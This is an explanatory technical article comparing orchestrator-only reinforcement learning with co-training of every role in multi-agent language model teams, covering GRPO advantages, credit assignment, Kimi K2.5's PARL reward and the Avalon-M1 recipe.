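# Training only the orchestrator or training every role in multi-agent language models

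## Orchestrators, subagents and the reward they share

In a multi-agent language model, several running copies, or instances, of one or more language models work on the same task. Each instance has its own context, which is the text it can read at that moment, including its instructions, what it has written so far and its search results. Many instances can run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their contexts. In *Building multi-agent systems*, the AI company Anthropic recommends that newcomers have one instance, the orchestrator, receive the task, delegate parts of it to other instances, called subagents, and write the final answer. Papers also call the orchestrator the main agent, lead agent or planner, and the subagents workers or executors.

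Developers can build such a team with prompts alone. They can also train it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If they train it, they must choose which roles to update. Some update only the orchestrator and keep the subagents frozen, with fixed weights, as in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Others update every role from the team's result, as Zarov, Course and colleagues did in *Avalon-M1* (2026).

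The research is recent and covers only part of what companies deploy. Nearly all the representative work that Zhang (2026) plotted in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* dates from the eighteen months ending in mid-2026. Zhang found Kimi to be the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, run agents in parallel, but had not disclosed whether they train the coordination.

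### One question through a team

Suppose a user asks which of four drug makers spent the largest share of its revenue on research last year. A single instance could read all four annual reports, but answers tend to get worse as the context fills with irrelevant text. An orchestrator instead writes four briefs, the texts that assign subtasks to subagents. Each brief would name the company, the year, the two figures to find and the form of the reply. In Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and standing instructions, and another that sends it a task. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, also lets the orchestrator choose the underlying model and tools for each subagent.

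Each subagent begins with little more than its instructions and its brief, and it doesn't see the user's question unless the brief repeats it. It searches and reads documents, possibly misreading some, then sends the orchestrator a report that is usually far shorter than the work behind it. In an example from Anthropic, a customer-service subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and passes on 50 to 100. This saves tokens only in the orchestrator's context. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens in total as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

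Information can also be lost between subagents. If one subagent notices that its company counts acquired research projects as research spending, the other three will not learn this unless the orchestrator tells them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck for this reason and warns that details often disappear after several such handoffs.

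The orchestrator then reads the four reports, compares the ratios and names a company. A grading program checks the name against a stored answer and returns 1 or 0. This score is the outcome reward, which measures the team's final result and not the individual steps. The complete attempt, including every instance's text and tool calls, is called a rollout.

So a single score covers the work of all five instances. The team can still score 1 when a subagent gets its figure wrong, if the error doesn't change which company comes first, and one bad report can bring the score to 0 even when the other three are flawless. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each instance's output contributed to the result. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this is hard here because the grader can check the final answer directly, but there is no answer key for the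 subtasks, which the orchestrator made up during the attempt.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A language model writes text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token given its context and drawing one. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and the sum of their logarithms is its log-probability, which is easier to work with. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction of change in the weights that raises the text's probability fastest. Reinforcement learning multiplies this gradient by a coefficient, which makes the text more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

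*DeepSeekMath* (2024) put several training methods into this common form. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates chosen examples, the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning it depends on the reward, though the raw reward makes a poor coefficient. With scores of 1 and 0, a success on a trivial question would count as much as a success on a hard one, and failures would contribute nothing. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. The coefficient for attempt i is its advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it scored than the rest of the group:

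Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the drug-maker team makes four attempts and only the first and fourth are correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes the model's text from the first and fourth attempts somewhat more likely and its text from the other two somewhat less likely.

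GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the direct extension to teams, which gives an attempt's advantage to every output of every agent that took part. If a subagent misread a table in the fourth attempt and the team still named the right company, the output with the misreading gets an advantage of +1, like every other output in that attempt.

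Papers treat the standard deviation differently, so their advantages are not directly comparable. The figures above follow Feng and colleagues, who average the squared deviations over all N rollouts. Averaging over N − 1 instead would give advantages of about ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. Kimi K2.5 subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5.

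*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If only one of sixteen attempts succeeds, that success has an advantage of 3.87 with the division, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5, so the lone success counts for a little under twice as much.

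When all attempts score the same, the standard deviation is zero and comparing them provides no training signal. Some implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and others discard the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement among the attempts and prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, it equals the size of the training update. So if a team fails all sixteen attempts, the outcome reward provides no training signal for any role, however good some of the subagents' reports were.

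### The team's gradient, role by role

The probability of a team rollout is again a product. It contains the probabilities of the orchestrator's tokens, those of each subagent's tokens, and those of whatever the search engine and other tools returned. The tools do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. Taking logarithms turns the rest into a sum with a separate term for each role:

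gradient = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Aᵢ ∇log π(orchestrator's tokens in rollout i) + Σₖ Aᵢ ∇log π(subagent k's tokens in rollout i) ]

Here π is the probability that an instance's weights give to its tokens in the context where it wrote them, ∇ is the gradient, and k indexes the subagents. In the worked example, the orchestrator's terms have the coefficients +1, −1, −1, +1, and so do each subagent's. Practical implementations also average over tokens or outputs and limit how much a single update can reinforce any one token, but they still sum over roles.

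Training designs differ in which terms they keep and which weights those terms move.

| Design | Terms in the sum | Weights that move |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-only training | The orchestrator's | The orchestrator's |
| Co-training with separate networks | Every role's | Each role's own, from its own terms |
| Co-training with a shared network | Every role's | One set, from all the terms together |

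Orchestrator-only training freezes the subagents, so their terms can be left out and the orchestrator's terms make up the whole gradient. The subagents are part of the orchestrator's environment, like the search engine. The briefs still improve because the orchestrator writes them, and a vague brief that leads to a wrong answer gets the −1 of its rollout.

The subagents' reports also appear in the orchestrator's context, but training has to skip, or mask, those tokens because the orchestrator did not write them. *PARSER* (2026), a system for answering questions about long documents, trains a lead agent to work with a frozen off-the-shelf model and masks the findings that model returns.

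Developers can also choose which roles to train without using reinforcement learning. *DynaFlow* (2026) trains only its main agent, using supervised training on a teacher model's plans from attempts that ended in correct answers.

Co-training updates the orchestrator and the subagents from the same team rollouts. A subagent's report is also masked here when the orchestrator reads it, but the subagent is still trained on the report it wrote. Saying that messages from other agents "carry no loss" therefore does not mean that the agents that wrote them go untrained. When the roles have separate networks, Feng and colleagues' software sorts the collected text by network, and each update changes only the network that produced the text.

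A shared network uses one set of weights for every role, so the terms of all roles add up in the same weights instead of being partitioned. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses such a network, with a planner and workers that differ only in their prompts. Training on what a subagent wrote while searching an annual report can therefore change how the orchestrator words its next brief.

In either form of co-training, a developer can replace the shared Aᵢ with a separate advantage for each role, or each instance, based on an estimate of its contribution. Much of the work on credit assignment is about how to make that estimate.

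### Three choices behind one label

The statement "we freeze the subagents" leaves at least one of three choices about a training run unspecified, and published accounts often conflate the three.

One choice is whose tokens enter the training loss, which is to say which terms stay in the sum above.

Training setups also differ in which weights run the subagents during training. The weights can come from a different model, as in PARSER, from a checkpoint (a saved earlier version of the model being trained), as in Kimi K2.5, or from the live network itself. In the last case, masking the subagents' tokens does not freeze the subagents. Each update to the orchestrator also changes the weights the subagents run on at the next step, so their behaviour drifts even though no reward is applied to their text. The gradient is also incomplete, because it omits some of the ways those weights affect the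 score. A careful description of a training run would therefore include both whether the subagents' tokens were masked and whether the subagents were frozen.

Developers must also choose which weights run the subagents after release. The Kimi orchestrator was trained with frozen subagent checkpoints, small ones first and larger ones later, but the report describes the subagents in its tests as "K2.5-based". If that means the finished model, the orchestrator directed subagents it had not trained with, and the model also worked as a subagent, a role for which this stage of training had never rewarded it. Releasing one co-trained network for all roles avoids this mismatch, unless a customer substitutes a cheaper model for the subagents.

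### What depends on the choice

Developers who freeze the subagents most often cite stability as the reason. When several roles learn at once, each role's environment keeps changing because the others are changing, a problem called non-stationarity. A brief that worked with last week's subagents may not work with this week's. *Kimi K2.5* cites training instability and ambiguous credit as grounds for updating the orchestrator alone. However, Zarov and colleagues trained teams of up to nine agents on one shared advantage and reported that this simple recipe "is enough". These positions conflict as general claims, though each may hold in its own setting.

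Performance includes both the quality of the answers and the time they take. When subagents work in parallel, the total number of steps overstates that time. Critical steps are the steps in the longest chain, so among parallel branches only the slowest counts. If the four drug-maker lookups take 6, 8, 8 and 20 steps, and the orchestrator takes one step to send the briefs and one to answer, the team takes 44 steps in total but only 22 critical steps.

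*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, below that of the supervised checkpoint, whether it trained the main agent alone or all roles with shared credit.

The choice also determines which effects of its actions each trained copy is rewarded for considering. A frozen subagent's weights do not change, whatever effect its report has on the final answer. A co-trained subagent gets +1 or −1 depending on the whole team's result, so over many rollouts training favours reports that help the orchestrator and the other subagents succeed, even when those reports require extra work from the subagent. If the roles share a network, this reward trains the same weights in every role. Effects on anyone else, such as misleading a user or overloading a website with searches, count only if they change the score.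 The reward formula does not determine whether a model trained with it will weigh the interests of other instances, or of people, in situations that training never covered.

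## Training the orchestrator against frozen subagents

In orchestrator-only training, the orchestrator is the only learner, and the frozen subagents are part of its fixed environment. Over many attempts, it gets better at dividing tasks, wording briefs and judging reports, while the subagents answer any given brief only as well as they did at the start. Zhang describes this as the cheapest and most common way to train an orchestrator.

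### The procedure in order

Developers first choose the subagents' model and freeze its weights. In *E³-ORCH*, for instance, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) started the orchestrator and its subagents from the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights. They then trained only the orchestrator's copy.

The orchestrator also needs training tasks on which delegation helps. If one instance can comfortably finish every task alone, creating subagents brings no benefit. For *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot's team wrote synthetic prompts that a single instance would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required wide search across many independent sources, and others required deep search, with several lines of reasoning to combine at the end. The team also added tasks involving long-document analysis and bulk file downloads. None of the prompts included an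 instruction to work in parallel.

The team then attempts each task several times. Zhang notes that a method like GRPO multiplies the computation needed by the size of its comparison group, so a group of eight attempts needs eight runs of the whole team. Freezing the subagents saves only the later computation of updates from their text, because they still have to generate all of that text in every run. Moonshot's software lets a running task start further subtasks and manages up to 100,000 agent tasks at once.

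When the scores are in, the training program keeps the orchestrator's own reasoning, briefs and final answer and masks the subagents' reports.

Finally, the program updates the orchestrator. For each task, Moonshot's team scores the attempts, subtracts the group's mean reward r̄ from each attempt's reward rⱼ, and adjusts the weights to increase

(1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ [ clip(ρᵢⱼ, α, β) · (rⱼ − r̄) − τ (log ρᵢⱼ)² ]

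N is the number of generated tokens in the batch, and ρᵢⱼ is the probability of token i in attempt j under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Once this ratio leaves the range set by α and β, the reward no longer affects the update for that token. The last term, whose strength is τ, penalises large changes in the token's probability in either direction. PPO, an older and widely used method, limits the ratio in only one direction, depending on the sign of the advantage. Moonshot's team found its stricter limit essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls, which suggests that freezing the subagents is not enough to keep training stable.

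The program then repeats the cycle with the updated orchestrator and the same subagents.

### Why a masked live copy is not frozen

Frozen subagents give the same distribution of reports for the same brief throughout the training run, unless the tools or the web change. This is true whether they run on a separate model or on an earlier checkpoint of the orchestrator. A separate model may differ from the orchestrator from the start, while a checkpoint starts with similar knowledge and behavior and falls behind as the orchestrator learns.

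If the subagents instead run on the live network with their tokens masked, they drift with every update, and a little algebra shows why this matters. Let g be the gradient of the team's expected score through the orchestrator's tokens, and h the gradient through the subagents' tokens. With frozen subagents, a small step of size η along g changes the expected score by about

η |g|²

which is never negative. With a live copy, the same step also changes the subagents, and the total becomes

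η (|g|² + g·h)

The extra term g·h is positive when the change that helps the orchestrator also helps the subagents. When it is negative and larger in magnitude than |g|², the team gets worse even though the update follows the orchestrator's gradient exactly. Masking leaves h out of the calculation of the update, but the update still affects the subagents. For example, an update that favours shorter text might improve the orchestrator's briefs but remove needed evidence from the subagents' reports.

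### Kimi K2.5's reward

Moonshot calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The team says it freezes the subagents to avoid ambiguous credit assignment and unstable training. PARL addresses one of these problems more fully than the other.

Freezing the subagents removes the non-stationarity that their learning would cause, but it solves only part of the credit problem. A subagent's mistakes can't be reinforced when the team happens to succeed. However, the orchestrator's tokens are still scored on a result that depends partly on random variation in the subagents' work. An excellent brief gets a negative advantage if the subagent misreads a table and the team fails. Because the subagents' error rate for a given brief stays constant, this noise should average out over enough attempts. *Kimi K2.5* also credits freezing with "more robust convergence", but it includes no run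 with trained subagents for comparison, so it supports that claim only by argument.

The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The main part, r_perf, scores the team's final result. The other two are auxiliary rewards, each aimed at a particular failure.

The first failure is serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. Suppose that early in training it solves 40% of tasks alone but only 30% when it delegates, because its briefs are still poor. The outcome reward then makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator gets too little practice to improve its briefs. The r_parallel term rewards it for creating subagents. A bonus of 0.2 would raise the expected reward for delegating to 0.5, against 0.4 for working alone. If practice later raises the success rate with delegation to 60%, delegating has the higher expected reward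 even without the bonus.

Such a bonus can lead to the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The r_finish term counters this by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. This guard is imperfect because trivial subtasks are easy to complete, and Moonshot's team does not explain how the program judges completion.

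The auxiliary terms can also give the orchestrator a training signal when every attempt at a task fails. In that case r_perf provides no signal, but the attempts may still differ in how much they delegated, so r_parallel can give some of them a positive advantage. This keeps exploration going, but it also reinforces choices that have not yet produced a correct answer.

For this reason the team gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only the final result counts. Zhang warns that serial collapse can return as the bonuses shrink, and considers a gradual reduction safer than an abrupt one. In Moonshot's training curves, accuracy and average parallelism rise together. The company has not published the weights or the schedule, and Zhang thinks the public material is enough to identify the method but not to reproduce it.

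### Time limits and larger subagents

Moonshot's team also limits each attempt by its critical steps instead of its total steps. It divides an attempt into stages, in each of which the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents, and counts

critical steps = Σₜ ( orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t )

In the drug-maker example, adding a fifth subagent to recheck one of the short lookups would leave the count at 22, while splitting the 20-step lookup into two 10-step lookups would reduce the count to 12. The measure therefore rewards dividing the longest task. It does not penalise extra subagents that finish before the slowest one, although each uses tokens and costs money.

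To save computation, the team first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and then switched to larger ones. *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents as fixed intermediate checkpoints but doesn't say which ones. The Kimi model has 1.04 trillion weights, so the small subagents were presumably checkpoints of a smaller model. The switch changes the orchestrator's environment once, at a time the developers choose, and training continues afterwards, so the orchestrator has time to adapt its briefs to the larger subagents.

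On the published evidence, PARL trains only the orchestrator from beginning to end. Zhang lists PARL's "first stage" as an example of orchestrator-only training, which implies a later stage of some other kind, but the Kimi report, including its appendices, describes no such stage. The only progressions it describes are the move from small to larger subagents and the gradual removal of the auxiliary rewards. Moonshot's launch post for *Kimi K2.5* likewise mentions only frozen subagents. For the successor, K2.6, Zhang cites an increase from 100 to 300 subagents and from 1,500 to 4,000 coordinated steps, but treats these figures as facts about deployment, not training.

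### What the Kimi results compare

On WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, the trained team reached an item-level F1 of 79.0%, against 72.8% for the same model working as a single agent. (The results table in *Kimi K2.5* gives 72.7%.) F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of required items that the system found. The team also reached a given F1 faster. Its speedup grew from 3 times at an F1 of 30% to 4.5 times at 70%, because the single agent's time rose steeply with the target while the team's stayed low. In its launch post for *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot gives the same ratios in critical steps and derives the saving in clock time from them.

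These comparisons are with a single agent, so they do not show how the system would have performed with co-trained subagents. They also do not separate the benefit of training the orchestrator from the benefit of having subagents, because Moonshot reports no benchmark score for an orchestrator that could delegate but had not been trained with PARL.

The gain is larger on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard web searches, where the single agent scored 60.6% and the team 78.4%. Most of that gain doesn't require subagents, because the single agent reached 74.9% with a simple rule that discards its history whenever the context grows too long. The team could also take more steps, up to 100 for each subagent in addition to the orchestrator's 15.

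In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, the orchestrator was given 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files. It created 32 subagents to analyse one file each, then nine more to cut clips, and built a web page from the results. This shows the scale that delegation can reach, but it is weaker evidence that the decision to delegate was learned, because the orchestrator's written reasoning refers to a file of standing instructions that called for parallel subagents on large videos.

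### Credit among the orchestrator's own decisions

When the subagents are frozen, all the credit goes to the orchestrator, but it makes many decisions in each attempt. It may divide the task well and then choose the wrong subagent, and a single advantage reinforces or discourages both decisions. PARL's auxiliary rewards favour delegation in general without measuring whether a particular delegation helped. That would require comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise, which an ordinary attempt does not show.

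Liu and colleagues run it. Their orchestrator works towards one intermediate objective, or milestone, at a time. For each milestone it writes a plan that lists the subtasks, the subagent for each and which subtasks depend on others. During training, the program goes back to the point in a finished attempt where the orchestrator chose a milestone or a plan, keeps everything before that point, draws a new choice and reruns the rest. In the drug-maker example, it might keep the first milestone, finding the research figures, and compare a plan with one brief per company against a plan that gives all four companies to one subagent.

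The program then scores each decision by the attempts that followed from it, adjusting for how few there may be. A decision's performance reward is the probability that its true success rate exceeds that of a hypothetical decision that failed every time in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, two in four give 0.92, and four in four give more than 0.99. A plain average would rank one success in one attempt above two in four and equal to four in four.

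When Liu and colleagues replaced the branching attempts with independent ones, average performance fell from 52.3 to 48.8 on mathematics and from 14.2 to 10.0 on deep research. Replacing only the performance reward with a plain average lowered performance by 1.7 to 3.3 points. The subagents were frozen in all of these runs, so freezing them does not remove the problem of ambiguous credit.

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of comparison. Its orchestrator, also a 7-billion-weight model, writes the full specification of a team before any work begins, including each worker's duty, its model size (7, 14 or 32 billion weights) and whose output it will read. During training, the program makes one edit to a specification by removing a link between workers, replacing a tailored duty with a generic one, or assigning a smaller model. It then runs the original and edited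 versions and applies the difference in reward only to the tokens that specify the edited item.

On three benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and cut the workers' token use by 10% to 32%. It also raised recorded token use in training by about a fifth. Freezing the workers helps limit that increase because the program can store their outputs and reuse them wherever an edit leaves a worker's inputs unchanged. If the workers were also being trained, the stored outputs would soon no longer represent what they would write.

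According to Zhang, an earlier system called Puppeteer also keeps its agents frozen and trains a central controller to choose which one should act next. Liu and colleagues compared it with their own method, using the same orchestrator model and subagents for both. Puppeteer scored 14.3 and their method scored 20.5 on GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that need research and tools.

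### Subagents behind an interface

Developers sometimes have to freeze the subagents. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, so developers can use them as subagents but have no access to their weights.

In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a system for training an orchestrator with frozen subagents. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish. To delegate, it specifies an instruction, the relevant context, a set of tools and a model, and the system creates a matching subagent. The orchestrator doesn't depend on how a subagent works internally, so developers can replace one subagent with another.

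Ruan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as the orchestrator, with Google's Gemini-3-Flash as the subagent. The orchestrator learned by imitating about 2,000 example attempts that the team had collected with Gemini-3-Flash, not by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 56.97% to 68.48%, which shows how much an orchestrator can improve while its subagents stay frozen. The average cost per task also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68, and the trained orchestrator made 56% more delegation attempts. Some of the gain may therefore come from trying more often rather than delegating better.

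Writing good briefs is part of the orchestrator's skill, because a frozen subagent can evidently perform quite differently depending on its brief. In a separate test on 50 GAIA questions, Ruan and colleagues varied only the context each subagent received. Accuracy was 86% when subagents saw just their instruction, 84% when they inherited the orchestrator's entire context, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what was relevant.

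### How far fixed subagents limit the team

Orchestration can make up for only some of the subagents' errors. For example, if a question requires two facts and each subagent finds its fact with probability 0.7, the team finds both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, assuming the errors are independent.

The orchestrator can improve on this with the same subagents by sending out each search twice. The chance that at least one of two subagents finds a given fact is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, and the chance of getting both facts is 0.91², or 83%. Alternatively, the developer could train the subagents until each succeeds with probability 0.85. The table shows how the two improvements combine.

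| Probability that a subagent finds its fact | One search per fact | Two searches per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 49% | 83% |
| 0.85 | 72% | 96% |

In this example, weaker subagents with duplication do better than stronger subagents without it. Duplication requires twice as many searches, but the copies can run in parallel and add little to the critical steps.

One assumption behind the 83% is that the orchestrator recognises the correct report when two disagree. If it chose at random, it would get the right fact 70% of the time, the same as with one search. Orchestrator-only training can teach it to recognise good reports, so this assumption may become more accurate as training goes on.

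The other assumption, independent errors, is harder to satisfy, because two subagents with the same weights and similar briefs are likely to fail on the same things. Suppose the subagent can never find 20% of facts, and finds each of the others with probability 0.875 per search. Its average success rate is still 0.7. With two searches per fact, the team now succeeds only 62% of the time, and no number of searches can raise that above 0.8², or 64%. The orchestrator might do better by writing a different brief or doing the search itself. Otherwise, fixing the remaining failures requires a better subagent.

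Published results suggest that the orchestrator and the subagents both matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained their orchestrator with Qwen2.5-7B subagents, then tested it with the stronger GPT-5-mini in their place, without retraining. Its GAIA score rose from 20.5 to 45.7. With the original subagents, the orchestrator's learned coordination did not make up for the weaker model, since a single GPT-5-mini instance answering directly scored 26.5.

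The results of Ruan and colleagues suggest the opposite. A single Gemini-3-Flash agent scored 49.09% on GAIA. With Gemini-3-Flash subagents, the untrained Qwen orchestrator scored 56.97%, the trained one 68.48%, and a Gemini-3-Flash orchestrator 80.00%. Better orchestration raised the score by up to 23 points with the same subagent model, although the better orchestrators also spent more per task. Freezing the subagents seems to hurt performance least when they are already strong and most when they lack an ability that the orchestrator's instructions can't supply.

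### When the trained model also becomes the subagent

The systems in this section differ in how far they test an orchestrator with the subagents it had in training.

| Source | Subagents in training | Subagents in testing |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Fixed checkpoints, first small and then larger | "K2.5-based" |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, and separately GPT-5-mini |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 at three sizes | The same |

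If the updated Kimi checkpoint does serve as the subagent, the orchestrator's reports come from a different model, and strategies that suited the old one may no longer justify the extra compute. In the two-fact example, duplicating every search raises the success rate by 34 percentage points when subagents succeed with probability 0.7, but by only 23 when they succeed with probability 0.85. An orchestrator that learned to duplicate everything would still run twice as many searches for the smaller gain.

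Second, the update changed the model that now works as the subagent, although PARL never scored its work or its behavior towards the rest of the team in that role. Practice in judging reports might make the model more careful with its own evidence, but a habit of delegating might make it less persistent when it has to search by itself. Moonshot's team also trained the model by reinforcement learning on other tasks with tools, which may have made it a better searcher independently of PARL. One could measure the combined effect by running the finished orchestrator twice, once with the old checkpoints as subagents and once with the finished model, but *Kimi K2.5* reports no such comparison.

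Replacing the subagent after training need not hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues switched the subagent to GPT-5-mini, their orchestrator still outscored every other method on all seven benchmarks. This is good evidence that the orchestrator's skills transferred to a stronger subagent. It doesn't show how much better an orchestrator trained with GPT-5-mini from the start would have been, or what happens when the new subagent is weaker. Zhang adds that the number of agents can also change between training and deployment, and that researchers have studied this too little.

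Developers can avoid the mismatch by releasing the old subagent checkpoint along with the orchestrator. Operators would then have to run two different models, which is demanding if each is as large as Kimi's. Their other option is to copy the updated weights into the subagents, freeze them again and continue training the orchestrator. This lets the orchestrator adapt to the new subagents, but it still doesn't train the model directly in the subagent role.

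## Training every role on the joint outcome

In co-training, developers run and score the team in the same way, but they use the team's score to train the subagents as well as the orchestrator. Nobody grades the subagents' reports directly.

### The procedure in order

Developers first decide which roles will share a network. Separate networks let each role develop its own skills, but each added network requires more computing resources. According to *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, a planner and K workers need K + 1 engines (the programs that run a model and generate its text) if each has its own network, but only one if they share a network. Training separate networks also takes more memory, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two running averages for every weight it trains.

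*NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own weights without training a full network for each one. It keeps one large network frozen and trains a small adapter for each agent. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the network's large matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable weights, 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Because training updates each agent's adapter, the agents are not frozen subagents, even though most of their weights never change.

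| Choice | Memory | Generating rollouts | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | One set of weights and training state | One engine for every role | Close to single-agent training, with more trajectories in each batch |
| One adapter per agent | One frozen network plus small adapters | One engine that switches adapters | Each trajectory has to reach the right adapter |
| Separate networks | A full set for each network | One engine per network, with uneven workloads | A separate update for each network |

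The program then runs the team and records a trajectory of everything each instance reads and writes. This record has to be exact because the update compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. Converting finished text back into tokens can split it differently, so Zarov and colleagues store the original tokens and their log-probabilities.

Next, the program scores the final answer, computes the attempt's advantage and copies it to every trajectory in the attempt. Computing the advantage before copying keeps team size from affecting it. Suppose one attempt succeeds with one subagent and another fails with nine. The mean reward of the two attempts is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. If the program copied the rewards first, it would average two 1s and ten 0s and get a mean of 0.17. The success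 would then have an advantage of +0.83 and the failure −0.17.

The program also has to balance the roles, since an attempt has one orchestrator trajectory and perhaps ten from subagents. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, average first over each instance's tokens and then over the instances:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σₐ (1/Tᵢₐ) Σₜ L(token t, Aᵢ)

G is the number of attempts, Nᵢ the number of instances in attempt i, Tᵢₐ the number of tokens that instance a wrote, and L the clipped training objective for one token. The first rule gives every instance in an attempt equal weight, while *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* divides by the total number of tokens in the attempt. If the orchestrator writes 2,000 tokens and each of four subagents writes 5,000, the orchestrator has 20% of the weight under the first rule and 9% under the second. With ten such subagents, those shares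 fall to 9% and 4%.

Under both rules, a large team has the same total weight as a small one. Xu and colleagues explain that without this limit, attempts with many subagents would dominate the update, and the orchestrator could start launching more of them without improving the answer. Feng and colleagues make a different adjustment, computing advantages separately for each agent.

When the final answer has a valid format, Xu and colleagues also drop the trajectories of any instance that ran out of context or turns, so that a failed subagent doesn't get credit for its teammates' success. This crude form of credit assignment catches only failures that a program can detect without judging the work.

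Finally, the program updates the weights, and the next batch comes from a changed orchestrator working with changed subagents.

### What the extra training costs

Most of the training time goes to running the team, which orchestrator-only training also has to do. Xu and colleagues found that generating rollouts took nearly 90% of each training step. Computing updates for all the roles took no more than the remaining tenth or so, and freezing the subagents would have saved only part of that. It would have saved more if the program could also reuse stored reports, as Chen and colleagues do.

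The total amount of computing is still large for a small model. Xu and colleagues trained a four-billion-weight network for 150 steps, which took about 3,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. They used 32 chips for the team and 16 for a single-agent version. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* used 128 of Nvidia's A800 chips for its experiments with a 14-billion-weight network.

Xu and colleagues update the network only after the slowest attempt has finished, so much of the time is spent waiting. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an alternative that the company uses for nearly all its reinforcement learning. The software starts new attempts as old ones finish, and interrupts unfinished attempts to update the weights. Short attempts finish first and can dominate the early batches, so the software can discard some of them.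 It also masks tokens from model versions that are too old.

Zarov and colleagues likewise let an attempt begin under one version of the weights and finish under a later one, so in a co-trained team every member can change mid-task. Their software uses a single copy of the weights for both generation and training. This avoids copying new weights between machines, but generation has to pause during each update.

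### One advantage for nine agents

Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning published their Avalon-M1 recipe in November 2026. They gave every token the team generated the same outcome advantage, without estimating each agent's contribution. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active at a time. They fine-tuned an Nvidia base model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2, before starting reinforcement learning.

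One network fills the roles of a chief executive (CEO) and up to eight specialists. The CEO plans the organisation, writes each specialist's role description, and can hire or fire specialists during the task. The specialists have more freedom than a subagent that returns one report and then stops. They stay until the task ends or the CEO fires them. They share files, post on a message board, and can read a teammate's full working record, so information doesn't have to pass through the CEO.

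The team's reward is the sum of everything its members earn from the task, so no agent gets individual credit for the outcome. The training program compares 16 attempts at each task and discards the group if they all receive the same reward. It does target some particular agents or choices, penalising the tokens of a turn with a faulty tool call and masking long repetitions. It also penalises teams that hire fewer specialists than their budget allows, which serves much the same purpose as Kimi's bonus for creating subagents. The pressure to form large teams therefore comes partly from the designers.

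An undivided advantage can still teach an individual agent something, if there are enough attempts. Suppose the drug-maker team succeeds 70% of the time when a subagent's report gives the unit of each figure, and 50% when it doesn't, with both kinds of report equally common. The average reward is 0.6, so reports with units have an average advantage of +0.1 and those without have −0.1. A single attempt shows little about the effect of giving units, because many other things also affect whether the reward is 1 or 0. The difference in average reward between the two kinds reaches twice its standard error after about 90 attempts.

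Zarov and colleagues therefore used large batches, starting with 200 groups and later increasing to 900. They think even these were smaller than ideal, and they don't know whether the method would work for hundreds of agents. There was some precedent for expecting it to work with a few. They point out that in the video game StarCraft, agents trained only on a team reward had matched methods built to assign individual credit.

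### The time limit and the curricula

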